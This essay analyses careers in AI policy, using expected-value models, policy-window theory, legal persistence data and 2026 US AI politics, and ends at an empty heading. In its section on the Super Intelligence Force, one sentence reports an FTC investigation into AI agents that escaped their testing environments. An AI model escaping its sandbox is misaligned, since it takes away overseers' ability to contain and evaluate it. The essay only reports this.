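80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* advises people to limit the possible harm first, then seriously consider the path that would do the most good if things go well, for example in the top 5 or 10 per cent of scenarios. It argues that a 10 per cent chance of saving 200 lives is better than a 90 per cent chance of saving 10, because the expected numbers are 20 and nine. The arithmetic is correct, but ranking paths by their best scenarios can favour one with lower expected impact. Suppose one path has a 10 per cent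 chance of 100 units of impact and otherwise achieves nothing, while another has a 10 per cent chance of 60 units and otherwise achieves 10. The first has the better upside, but it averages 10 units and the second averages 15.

80,000 Hours also argues that people who aim higher face less competition, because most people avoid long shots. That may be true of founding a very large nonprofit, but it seems unlikely for AI policy fellowships, since IAPS turned down more than 99 per cent of applicants. The article also warns about overconfidence. More than 75 per cent of players in the top division of American college basketball expected to turn professional, and only 2 per cent did. It adds that an option with a very high estimated value will probably look worse on further investigation. Advisers who tell people to aim for the top should therefore also tell them how often people succeed.

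The graduate's likely influence could be far below the average. With σ = 2, the median person has about a seventh of the average influence, and 84 per cent of people fall below the average. The most promising 1 per cent have an expected influence of about nine times the average, but even they would typically end up with less than twice the average. If she cares only about how much good she does, expected impact is still the right basis for her choice. But if years without visible results would make her quit, her estimate of A is too high unless it allows for that. She should ask whether she would still be glad to have done the job if her influence turned out close to the median.

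A group that cares only about its total influence doesn't mind which members succeed, but it needs to decide how many to support. In the example, the most promising 10 of 1,000 candidates have 9 per cent of the expected influence. The next 90 have 30 per cent, so each has about 3.3 times the average. A funder that concentrated on the first 10 would miss most of the influence it could have predicted, and those 10 may be the most likely to succeed without its support.

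A programme worth funding could easily look like a failure. If each of 35 fellows has a 3 per cent chance of joining the top 1 per cent, the chance that none of them does is about one in three.

### Data that would measure the distribution

No one has measured the distribution of influence in AI policy. Researchers would need to follow everyone who entered the field in a given year, including those who later left, and ask assessors to rate each person's prospects at the start. They would then take a random sample of decisions, including failed bills, and use process tracing to estimate how many percentage points each person contributed. A mover design, which follows people as they change posts, would help isolate the person's contribution, and comparing successive holders of the same post would help isolate the post's. Changes in the influence of people who stayed in one post would give some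 idea of how much the moment mattered. Comparing the early ratings with the results would show how much anyone could have predicted.

Researchers could start with existing data on Congress. Volden and Wiseman (2025), in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Interest & Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, score members separately in 21 issue areas. None of these is AI, but researchers could apply the same method to AI bills. The scores would cover only the members who sponsor bills, not their staff or outside experts. Even a full study of 300 entrants would have only three people in its top 1 per cent, so misjudging one person's part in one law could greatly change the result.

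## Allowing for policy windows and the time available

The comparison of the graduate's two offers used the same 30 per cent chance of a policy window for both jobs, so W cancelled out. That works only if she could act over the same years in either job. If she could influence a bill next year while working in Congress, but would need four years at the think tank before officials listened to her, different windows would be open to her in each job, and at the think tank she might miss the one that mattered. W therefore depends on when windows open, how long she takes to get ready, and how many years people have left to change the outcome.

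### Why policy changes in bursts

The idea of a policy window comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes problems, proposals and politics as three streams that develop largely separately. Problems reach officials through disasters, statistics and complaints. Specialists work on proposals for years, often before anyone has asked for them. Politics changes with elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives officials a reason to act, and someone then has to connect a proposal to the problem and the politics before it closes. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who put their time into making that connection. Some windows open on a schedule, with elections, annual budgets or expiring laws, while others follow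 unexpected crises.

Kingdon drew on 247 interviews in federal health and transport policy between 1976 and 1979, and on 23 case studies that included ideas that made no progress. He judged policy entrepreneurs at least somewhat important in 15 of the 23. This supports the view that individuals matter, but his interviewees worked in policy themselves and may have overrated the influence of people like them.

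In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found a similar pattern by tracking decades of press coverage and congressional hearings on subjects such as nuclear power, smoking and pesticides. Policy on a subject tended to stay much the same while a small group of specialists controlled it, then changed quickly when new people and committees took an interest. In later work with James True, they examined yearly changes in federal spending authority from 1947 to 1995 and found far more tiny changes, and more very large ones, than a normal distribution would produce.

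The budget data are better evidence of bursts than the case studies, because nobody had to decide which episodes to count. But they can't show which year the next burst will come, or whether one person could have caused a burst.

Policy windows are also easy to identify in hindsight. If Congress passes a law after a crisis, an observer can say that a window opened, and if it does nothing, that there was no window or that nobody used it. The examples in 80,000 Hours' guide to US AI policy also cover very different lengths of time. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but took nine years to restrict cigarette advertising after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. A nine-year window is not much use for planning a career. To test a claim about windows, someone has to specify in advance the issue, the period and what would count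 as action, and keep a record of predicted windows that never opened.

### Preparing before an issue becomes prominent

80,000 Hours advises people to build expertise and contacts before an issue becomes "hot", because someone who switches to it after a policy window has opened may be too late. Its example is Covid-19, when long-time biosecurity specialists became trusted advisers on major decisions almost overnight. It also recommends staying flexible about where to work, since nobody knows which institutions will matter most in five years.

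The Covid example fits Kingdon's account well because the specialists had developed their proposals before the politics changed. But it describes the success of specialists who were consulted, and leaves out those who weren't, as well as people in other fields who spent a career preparing for a crisis that never came. Preparation raises a person's influence if a window opens, but takes the same effort either way.

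A person's party also determines which windows she can use, since congressional staff rarely switch parties and political appointees leave with their president. Civil servants can use windows under both parties, although they must carry out policies they may dislike. In its review of government careers, 80,000 Hours lists being inside government when a window opens as an advantage and the long time it takes to gain influence as a drawback. The graduate therefore has to choose her position years before she knows how she will use it.

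### Three AI windows since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified to the Senate, President Biden had issued a broad executive order on AI, and Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Few outsiders could have predicted the timing or that a chatbot would be the cause, but it was easier to foresee that governments would take up AI policy. Miles Brundage was telling people to prepare for AI policy work in 2017, and CSET opened in 2019, so anyone who acted on that advice had at least three years to prepare before ChatGPT's release.

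The Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China almost eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, so one of the period's most important AI decisions did not depend on the public's sudden interest. The policy window that ChatGPT opened was also not equally open everywhere. Senate leaders held nine forums on AI in late 2023 and published a roadmap in May 2024, but no comprehensive AI law followed. A staffer who had expected ChatGPT to open a window in Congress would have been right that AI would get more attention there, but wrong to expect a comprehensive law.

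The change of administration in January 2025 was much easier to foresee. The date was fixed, and the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order, so a person could prepare for both results even though nobody could be sure who would win. President Trump repealed it on his first day back in office and commissioned the AI Action Plan three days later. Dean Ball published his essay on AI safety under Republican leadership soon after the election, and five months later he was in the White House drafting the plan. The change of administration also closed the window for many of Biden's appointees and for proposals that built on his order.

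The autumn 2026 window opened at much shorter notice. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that on 13 September Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation, gave no specifics and blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces". The next day he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

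Some signs pointed towards action. In *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, published on 18 September, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported that the leaders of all the major AI companies had called for a slowdown and urgent federal legislation, and predicted that Trump's position would later hurt him politically. In one poll, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. On 17 September, Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails.

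Other evidence suggested the opposite. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) described the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley as "remarkably durable" less than two weeks before the announcement. Someone weighing all this in mid-September might reasonably have expected the White House to do something eventually, but predicting a task force within three weeks would have taken luck.

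Trump's tone had changed more than his choice of allies, however, and the alliance gave a fair idea of what form the action would take. The week before the announcement, he hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord, which would in effect let the industry police itself (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). Basu (2026) writes in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* that the president and the industry were now partners in the same bet, and neither could plausibly deny responsibility if it went wrong.

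It is also uncertain how much anyone could do with this window. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the force has no statutory authority or budget, and that the one-page accord sets no penalties or timeline. Kingdon observed that a window can close because officials feel they have dealt with the problem, even if they have done little. The force could have that effect, but it could also produce new rules. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that by mid-October it had begun work to a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents.

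Only the window that opened with an election had a date people could plan around. For the other two, a well-informed person could have foreseen the subject and perhaps the rough direction. This supports general preparation over timing a career to a particular event. Even so, these three cases are likely to overstate how predictable windows are, because all of them are known to have opened. A fair test would also count the times when people in AI policy expected a breakthrough and none came, as with the Senate's forums.

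### Who was drawn on in October 2026

Trump staffed the Super Intelligence Force with people who already held office. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it with Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and government personnel director Scott Kupor. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

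None of the four leaders had made a career in AI governance. Clayton is a lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he had his Senate hearing for his current post only in July. Michael and Kupor came from the technology industry. Ferguson had some direct involvement, since he had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. At least at the top, the president's trust and a senior post seem to have counted for more in October 2026 than knowledge of AI, whereas a biosecurity specialist in 2020 could expect officials to call because she knew about viruses.

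Company leaders were the other group with access. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed the accord, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The force is also meant to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

Outside experts had to move fast. Four days after the announcement, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported priorities from Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank. They covered industry self-regulation, the security of open-weight models (which anyone can download) and talks with China. A list produced that quickly almost certainly drew on earlier work, which makes it an example of Kingdon's stream of proposals. Its publication is not evidence that it influenced the task force.

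We can tell little from the leaders' names about who briefs them. The officials who had met almost daily about guardrails, and their staff, were probably the best placed to influence policy because they had options ready when the president changed course. We may learn their names only if someone later traces the drafts.

The short timeline excluded most people who were not already there. At the average federal hiring time of 98 days, a specialist who applied for a government job on the day of the announcement would have started around 10 January 2027, about a month before the 120 days ran out. She would have had a much better chance of influencing the force's first decisions if she had already worked for one of the four leaders, or had a former colleague who did.

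### Entering early or preparing longer

A simple model with illustrative inputs can compare getting into position quickly with preparing for longer. Suppose one policy window opens every five years on average. Under plan 1, the graduate is in position after one year and raises the probability of a good outcome by 0.5 percentage points in each window. Under plan 2, she first spends four years on a further degree and more senior experience, and then raises it by 1.5 points in each window. The model also assumes that, after some point, people like her can no longer change the outcome.

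Total influence = windows per year × years in position × effect per window

If decisions end in year 5, plan 1 gives her four years in position and a total of 0.2 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.4 points. Plan 2 gives her one year and 0.2 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.3 points.

| Decisions end in | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Year 5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Year 15 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

The plans tie when 0.5 × (T − 1) = 1.5 × (T − 4), where T is the year in which decisions end, which gives T = 5.5 years. The rate of windows cancels from both sides, so she doesn't need to know whether they come once every two years or once every ten. The rate is also hard to estimate. Three windows in about four years would suggest 75 per cent a year, but no one person could have used them all, because the first favoured people close to the Biden administration and the second favoured Republicans.

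The rate of policy windows does matter if it changes over time. Suppose windows open at a rate of 40 per cent a year until year 3, while politicians are still forming their views on AI, and 10 per cent a year after that. Plan 2 then misses the busiest period, and the point at which the plans tie moves from 5.5 years to 8.5.

The model also gives a value for W in the five-factor product. If the chance of a window is 20 per cent a year, someone who spends 19 months in position has about a 30 per cent chance of meeting at least one, which was the value of W for both offers. But the estimate of A for the committee route already included the chance that she would be in the post at the moment of decision. With that A, W should cover the whole decade, which gives 89 per cent, because measuring it only over her time in the post would count her short tenure twice.

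Plan 1 looks worse over 15 years because the model holds her effect at 0.5 points. In practice, she would gain skills and contacts on the job. If her effect rose to 1.5 points in year 6, plan 1 would yield 3.2 points by year 15, against 3.3 for plan 2, and the gap would stay at 0.1 points however long decisions continued. So before worrying about the deadline, she should find out whether people who enter early go on to senior posts or get stuck without a graduate degree. She can also shorten plan 2. If a one-year master's degree got her to the same level in three years instead of four, the two plans would tie at 4 years instead of 5.5.

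### How AI forecasts change the choice

In AI policy, people usually set the deadline at the point when AI will be powerful enough to take the important decisions out of their hands or make those decisions irreversible. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, publishes regular estimates. In the latest, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

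Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration comes from AI itself. They put the AI-driven part at 1.7 times the historical pace, or roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. But METR would not be surprised by an overall figure of 1.3 or 3, which by the same arithmetic would make the AI-driven part 1.2 or 2.4. One version of their model uses 1.2 for May, so the lower figure would mean hardly any change since then. Their other methods mostly give dates from early 2027 to the middle of 2028, so the forecast does not depend entirely on one calculation, although several of the methods extrapolate from Anthropic's recent progress.

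The forecasts have also moved a lot in one year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the original scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The big revision came less than three months later. Even under their most aggressive model, the new pace had less than a 4 per cent chance of occurring by November.

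Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, so this doesn't make the November forecast wrong. But someone who had started a four-year plan in August because of that month's forecast would have had reason to reconsider before her first term ended, and the next revision could go in either direction.

Others expect more time. Benjamin Todd's slowest scenario was a plateau lasting decades. In the May 2026 interview with Qureshi, he cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent, leaving 40 per cent for later or never. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when the technology works. They wrote before this year's acceleration,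 but faster research does not answer their argument unless the new systems can also speed up their own adoption, which is one of the points the two sides dispute.

For each of three outlooks, the table below gives the chances that decisions end in year 1, 3 or 15, counting from the end of 2026. These chances are invented and are not the forecasters' own.

| Outlook | Year 1 / 3 / 15 | Plan 1, no growth | Plan 1, with growth | Plan 2 |
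|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, close to the AI Futures Project's | 50% / 40% / 10% | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Mixed | 10% / 50% / 40% | 0.66 | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| Slow | 0% / 10% / 90% | 1.28 | 2.90 | 2.97 |

If her effect stays at 0.5 points under plan 1, plan 2 gives her more expected influence in every row, including the fast one. Most of her expected influence comes from the long scenario, even when it has only a 10 per cent chance, because it contains many more windows. If her effect grows on the job, plan 1 gives more in the fast and mixed rows and slightly less in the slow one. Moving from the slow outlook to the fast one therefore favours early entry, but less than the headlines about 2027 might suggest.

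The 50 per cent chance assigned to year 1 adds nothing to either plan, because she would not be in position in time under either. If she is sure that decisions will end in 2027, neither plan is any use to her, and she should look for something she can do now, perhaps by helping someone already in government. A senior official with an effect of 1.5 points from the first day would contribute 0.3 points in year 1 alone, as much as plan 2 gives the graduate in five years. On these numbers, Todd is right to give the two different advice, because the official should act on the short forecasts and the graduate can plan for longer ones.

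These totals treat a percentage point as equally valuable whenever it comes. It may be worth more in the short scenarios, perhaps because fewer people will have prepared for them or because rushed development is more dangerous. In the fast outlook, plan 1 without growth overtakes plan 2 if a point is worth about 2.4 times as much when decisions end in year 3 as when they end in year 15. In the mixed outlook, it must be worth 7.6 times as much. People who agree about the forecasts can still choose different plans if they value the short scenarios differently.

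For people who expect the key decisions within three to five years, 80,000 Hours suggests fellowships that place people in government quickly, congressional jobs that require only a bachelor's degree, and shorter or part-time master's programmes instead of law degrees and doctorates. In the model, these options either shorten plan 2 or make plan 1 more likely to succeed. They make sense under most of the forecasts, so she can adopt them without deciding which forecaster to believe. Her congressional offer fits this advice if the office would let her move on to legislative work.

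### Decisions after powerful AI arrives

Influence might increase when AI becomes very powerful, rather than stop as the model has assumed so far. Governments would have to decide who controls the new systems, how to share the gains and what to do about jobs. Qureshi's interview adds the concentration of power, the legal status of AI systems that might be sentient, and the governance of space. Many of these decisions can't be made in detail beforehand, because nobody yet knows what the systems will be like. On this view, the years after 2027 could contain more policy windows than the years before.

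Lifland and colleagues would reply that the later decisions may never come. They think companies are not on track to make such an AI share human aims, and that letting it improve itself would leave people in an extremely bad position, so they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they are right, only decisions made before the system exists will count, but the later period could matter most if they are right about the date and wrong about the danger. The graduate's choice therefore depends partly on a technical question about AI safety that she can't settle by studying politics.

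Her career capital might also lose its value. A minister whose AI adviser outperforms any expert may have little need for a human one, and power might pass to companies that no longer have to listen to officials. Contacts, trust and the legal authority of a post would probably keep their value longer than technical knowledge, since laws still require particular people to sign and vote. Todd expects relational skills and judgement in messy situations to become more valuable as AI automates other work.

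Suppose powerful AI arrives in year 3 and the chance of a policy window is then 60 per cent a year for five years. If people kept all their influence after it arrived, plan 1 (without growth) would yield 1.7 points in total in the model and plan 2 would yield 3.6. Plan 1 scores higher only if a person's effect per window falls below about a tenth of its earlier level. Someone who expects people in government to keep even a fifth of their present influence therefore has a reason to continue with a longer training, even if she accepts the shortest forecasts.

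## Judging whether influence does good or harm

The comparison of the graduate's two offers assumed a value, V, of $1 billion for a law requiring tests of advanced AI models. The true value depends on whether the law helps or backfires, how long it lasts and how much difference it makes each year.

### Help, no effect or harm

It is still hard to judge whether the opioid laws of 2016 and 2018 did good or harm, and death figures alone are not enough to decide. Deaths kept rising after Congress passed the laws, but they might have risen faster without them, and 80,000 Hours thinks the laws had some good provisions. Deaths might also have risen just as fast without the laws, or more slowly if tighter control of prescriptions pushed some patients towards illegal fentanyl.

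80,000 Hours warns that people in government may accidentally do harm by suppressing very beneficial technology, tying AI safety to one political camp, or giving the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is. The last two can happen even when a bill is good. Suppose a staffer raises a testing bill's chance of passing by two percentage points, but her party's campaign for it makes a later bill, worth twice as much, three points less likely to pass. That loss is equivalent to six points on the testing bill, but her record in office would include only the two-point gain.

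Now suppose a policy has a 60 per cent chance of doing one unit of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing one unit of harm:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

On these odds, only a fifth of the apparent value remains. The testing law is worth $200 million instead of $1 billion, and the estimate for the congressional job falls from $300,000 to $60,000.

Raising the chance of a good result from 60 to 70 per cent doubles the expected value to 0.4, which is as much as she would gain by doubling C. A careful review can achieve the same gain if she drops any policy that fails it. If the chance starts at 60 per cent and the review classifies policies correctly 80 per cent of the time, she has a 48 per cent chance of pursuing a good policy and an 8 per cent chance of pursuing a bad one, so the expected value is again 0.4.

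A think-tank researcher can often drop a proposal, but an aide whose boss has already announced a bill usually can't. If V differs between the two jobs only for this reason, the estimate becomes $96,000 for the think tank and $60,000 for Congress. V therefore cancels out of her comparison only if she would push the same policies in both jobs.

Her 60 per cent may also be too high. People tend to work on the policies they rate most highly, so those who overestimate a policy are more likely to promote it. She could ask a well-informed opponent of the policy for a probability before settling on her own.

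### A bill whose value depends on one section

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted, or overridden, some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written".

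The draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and let it license independent auditors. It would also have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for the safety plans that companies publish. Bullock approves of the light touch of California's SB 53, but sees a drawback in letting xAI comply by publishing a cursory, general plan. Illinois requires audits but lets companies choose and pay their auditors, and he expects auditors to compete by being easy on their customers.

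However, the draft would also have preempted any state law "specifically regulating" AI development. No earlier preemption law used that phrase, so nobody could be sure which laws it would override. Bullock would have accepted a narrower exchange, in which federal rules replaced only the state rules that served the same purpose.

Suppose the framework does five units of good and the broad preemption does seven units of harm (these numbers are invented). The bill would then do two units of net harm, and a staffer who makes it two percentage points more likely to pass does 0.04 units of expected harm. A colleague who narrows the preemption so that it does only one unit of harm makes the bill a net good of four units, an improvement of six. Even if the bill has just a 10 per cent chance of passing, she has added 0.6 units of expected good.

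Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption in their FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on 23 July with three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes preemption that covers the same functions as the act. In November Trahan proposed going further with a federal "floor" that would leave more protective state laws standing. Someone who helped write the June draft may therefore have contributed to a harmful bill or to the first version of a good one.

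### How long laws last

80,000 Hours thinks a harmful government policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think-tank report. Good policies should be hard to reverse for the same reason. The value of passing a law now therefore depends on persistence, the probability that a policy is still in force a given time after its adoption, and also on whether the law would have passed later:

V = v × Σ [P(in force in year t if it passes now) − P(in force in year t if it fails now)]

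Here v is the law's value in each year it is in force, and the sum runs over all the years that matter.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff estimated both probabilities by tracking more than 800 state policies that Americans voted on in close referendums since 1900. He used only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Whether a measure gets 49.5 or 50.5 per cent is largely luck, so the policies that narrowly passed should resemble those that narrowly failed, and the vote should explain most later differences between them. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

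A century later, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed a referendum were in force. So were just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed, because voters or legislators had adopted them in the meantime. Passing the referendum therefore raised the chance that a policy was in force by only about 40 percentage points. The gap was more than 40 points after 20 and 40 years as well, so most of the narrowing happened early.

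Charities that evaluate policy campaigns often assume that success brings a policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff thinks success probably gives a policy at least 100 extra years in force. A gap of 40 to 50 percentage points over a century amounts to only 40 to 50 extra years, though that is still at least eight times the usual assumption. Much of his estimate therefore depends on what happens after the period he could observe.

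His results would also raise our estimate for the testing law above the $382.5 million we got from our earlier guesses about whether it would pass anyway. If the gap fell to 45 points within the first year and stayed there, securing the 20-year law now would be worth about $460 million. If the gap fell steadily to 45 points over the 20 years, securing the law now would be worth about $725 million.

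Freitas-Groff argues that policies persist because people stop paying attention after the vote. He found no sign that people change their minds about a policy, and policies with large fiscal effects lasted about as long as those with small ones. But policies with more news coverage before the election were less persistent, and Congress often passed a weaker version of a bill that had failed. Determined campaigners can also reduce the effect of a single vote. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found that after a land-preservation referendum narrowly failed, municipalities held about 0.5 more referendums on average.

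AI policy attracts a lot of attention and well-funded opposition, so AI laws may not last as long as the average referendum measure. A law can also stay in force after it stops being useful, for example if it covers only models above a fixed amount of computing power and developers find ways to build dangerous ones with less. For someone who expects the important decisions to be over by 2030, whether a law lasts beyond then hardly matters.

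Persistence multiplies harm as much as benefit, unless governments repeal harmful policies sooner. Suppose our 60/40 policy would last 20 years if it helped, but only five if it did harm. Its expected value would be 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 5 = 10 units, half of the apparent 20, compared with 4 units if it lasted 20 years either way. Freitas-Groff's results give little reason to expect governments to repeal harmful policies sooner, since he concludes that many policies stay in place for reasons unrelated to what voters currently want. A staffer with doubts about a bill could try to add an expiry date, which would force legislators to reconsider it.

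### AI policies that governments soon changed

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it. A president can cancel an earlier order alone, but repealing a statute takes an act of Congress. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, created under Biden, outlasted his order under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the June draft would have written it into law. Someone who helped build the institute may therefore have had a more lasting influence than someone who helped write the order.

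The European Union kept its AI Act but in 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems, a change that a count of laws in force would miss. In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and the governor signed a replacement in May 2026 before any court had ruled on the suits. The new law relies mainly on notices, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says it drops many important safety and testing requirements.

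Federal preemption could end several state laws at once, but so far Congress has not enacted it. After the proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in 2025, Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans were circulating new wording that November. The administration then tried other means, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out:

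- In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

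EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law. By late November the courts had not settled the question. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 AI bills had left committee by mid-September but none had reached the full House. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which probably makes Trahan's floor more likely to pass and broad preemption less likely.

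Someone working in a state legislature should still allow for the risk of preemption. If a state testing law worth $50 million a year for 20 years faces a 20 per cent chance of preemption each year, its expected value falls from $1 billion to about $247 million. That estimate would be too low if the federal law adopted the same duties. Bullock notes that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53, so preemption could end California's law while applying much of it to the whole country.

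### From influence to lives saved

When a policy might prevent a catastrophe, V can be enormous. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, the online post discussed earlier, divided the safety field's 10 per cent chance of averting a disaster among its researchers. It then multiplied each share by the chance that advanced AI arrives and would cause a disaster by default, and by the number of lives at stake.

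The author put the chance of human-level AI within 50 years at about 50 per cent. If we add an invented 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and 10,000 researchers, each researcher lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in two million (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 / 10,000). That saves an expected 4,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, or about 50 million people if we also count 100 trillion who might live in the future.

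A policy career needs one more step, because its direct effect is on the probability of a law. In the original comparison, the graduate's expected influence was 0.03 percentage points in Congress and 0.024 at the think tank. Suppose the testing law would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points:

| Lives saved in expectation | Congressional office | Think tank |
|---|---|---|
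| Counting people alive now | 2,400 | 1,920 |
| Counting 100 trillion future people | 30 million | 24 million |
| People alive now, if the law is 40% likely to raise the risk equally | 480 | 384 |
| People alive now, if it is 55% likely to raise the risk equally | −240 | −192 |

The first two rows differ by a factor of 12,500 only because we counted different numbers of people. The ratio between the two jobs is the same in both rows, so larger stakes give her no reason to prefer either job. A commenter on the post made the same point about whole fields. Technical AI safety, AI policy and the prevention of engineered pandemics might all protect the same long future, so its value doesn't help anyone choose between them. The author agreed and said the main alternative had been an ordinary career, perhaps in academia.

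The author's argument is stronger against that alternative. The spreadsheet lets readers enter their own numbers, and the author found that safety work looked unimportant only under a specific combination of confident beliefs, such as being sure both that the work won't help and that humanity will soon die out anyway. But the author originally also thought unforeseen harm was unlikely to outweigh the benefits. Another commenter replied that safety research might make decision-makers feel safer than they are, and that concern about AI risk may have helped to inspire the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. The author then rewrote a similar passage to accept that the harm could be larger than the benefits. In the table, raising the chance of harm from 40 to 55 per cent turns hundreds of lives saved into hundreds lost, so whether the work does good or harm deserves at least as much attention as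 how much is at stake.

### Arguments against regulating early

Some opponents of early AI regulation think V is negative for most of the laws now proposed. They argue that technical thresholds will soon be outdated, that compliance costs favour the largest companies, that industry may capture its regulators, and that development may move to less careful countries. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, add that drastic measures against superintelligence could make matters worse if AI turns out to be a more normal technology.

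An advocate for one model bill estimated that it would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government about $60 million. The advocate reasoned that, at $1 million a life, even a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths would be worth $1 trillion. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the law reducing the risk. An opponent who believes that the law would make the same catastrophe 0.1 percentage points more likely, by driving development abroad, can use the same method to get minus $1 trillion. The cost of compliance is small in both calculations, so the dispute is over how companies and other governments would respond.

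Waiting may not keep the government out of AI, either. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that in practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, without due process and under powers Congress had not designed for AI. The FRONTIER Act would let a company challenge such an order at a rapid hearing, where the government would have to justify it. If officials are going to intervene anyway, an early law could limit their power as well as extend it.

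### Whether policy is what prevents a catastrophe

People who agree about the dangers of AI can still disagree about what a good law would achieve. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, debated the value of AI policy work with Ben Pace, who was sceptical of it but said he had thought about policy careers for no more than 20 to 30 hours. Pace thought a small group could achieve far more than it once could, but that policy was a poor place to look for big wins. Ngo replied that a single law can be a big win, because governments are large and can compel people to act. He pointed out that the eradication of smallpox and the development of the internet both depended on governments.

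They also disagreed about where the danger lies. Ngo expected researchers to find a technical way to make AI safe, but gave only even odds that anyone would provide the careful oversight it needed. Pace doubted that researchers would find a technical solution, but expected people to use it well if they did. To see the effect on V, suppose Ngo puts the chance of a technical solution at 80 per cent. Better oversight could then make the difference in 40 per cent of cases. If Pace puts the chance of a solution at 20 per cent and the chance of poor oversight at 10 per cent, better oversight could make the difference in only 2 per cent of cases.

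These numbers are invented, apart from Ngo's even odds, but they suggest how one informed person could value an oversight law 20 times as highly as another. The gap would be smaller for a law that slowed AI development, because researchers would have more time to find the solution Pace thought they would probably miss. Ngo also conceded that he and his allies did not yet know which policies to ask for. He took this as a reason for more policy research, which favours the think-tank job, at least until someone has a proposal worth passing.

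### Staff paid by philanthropists

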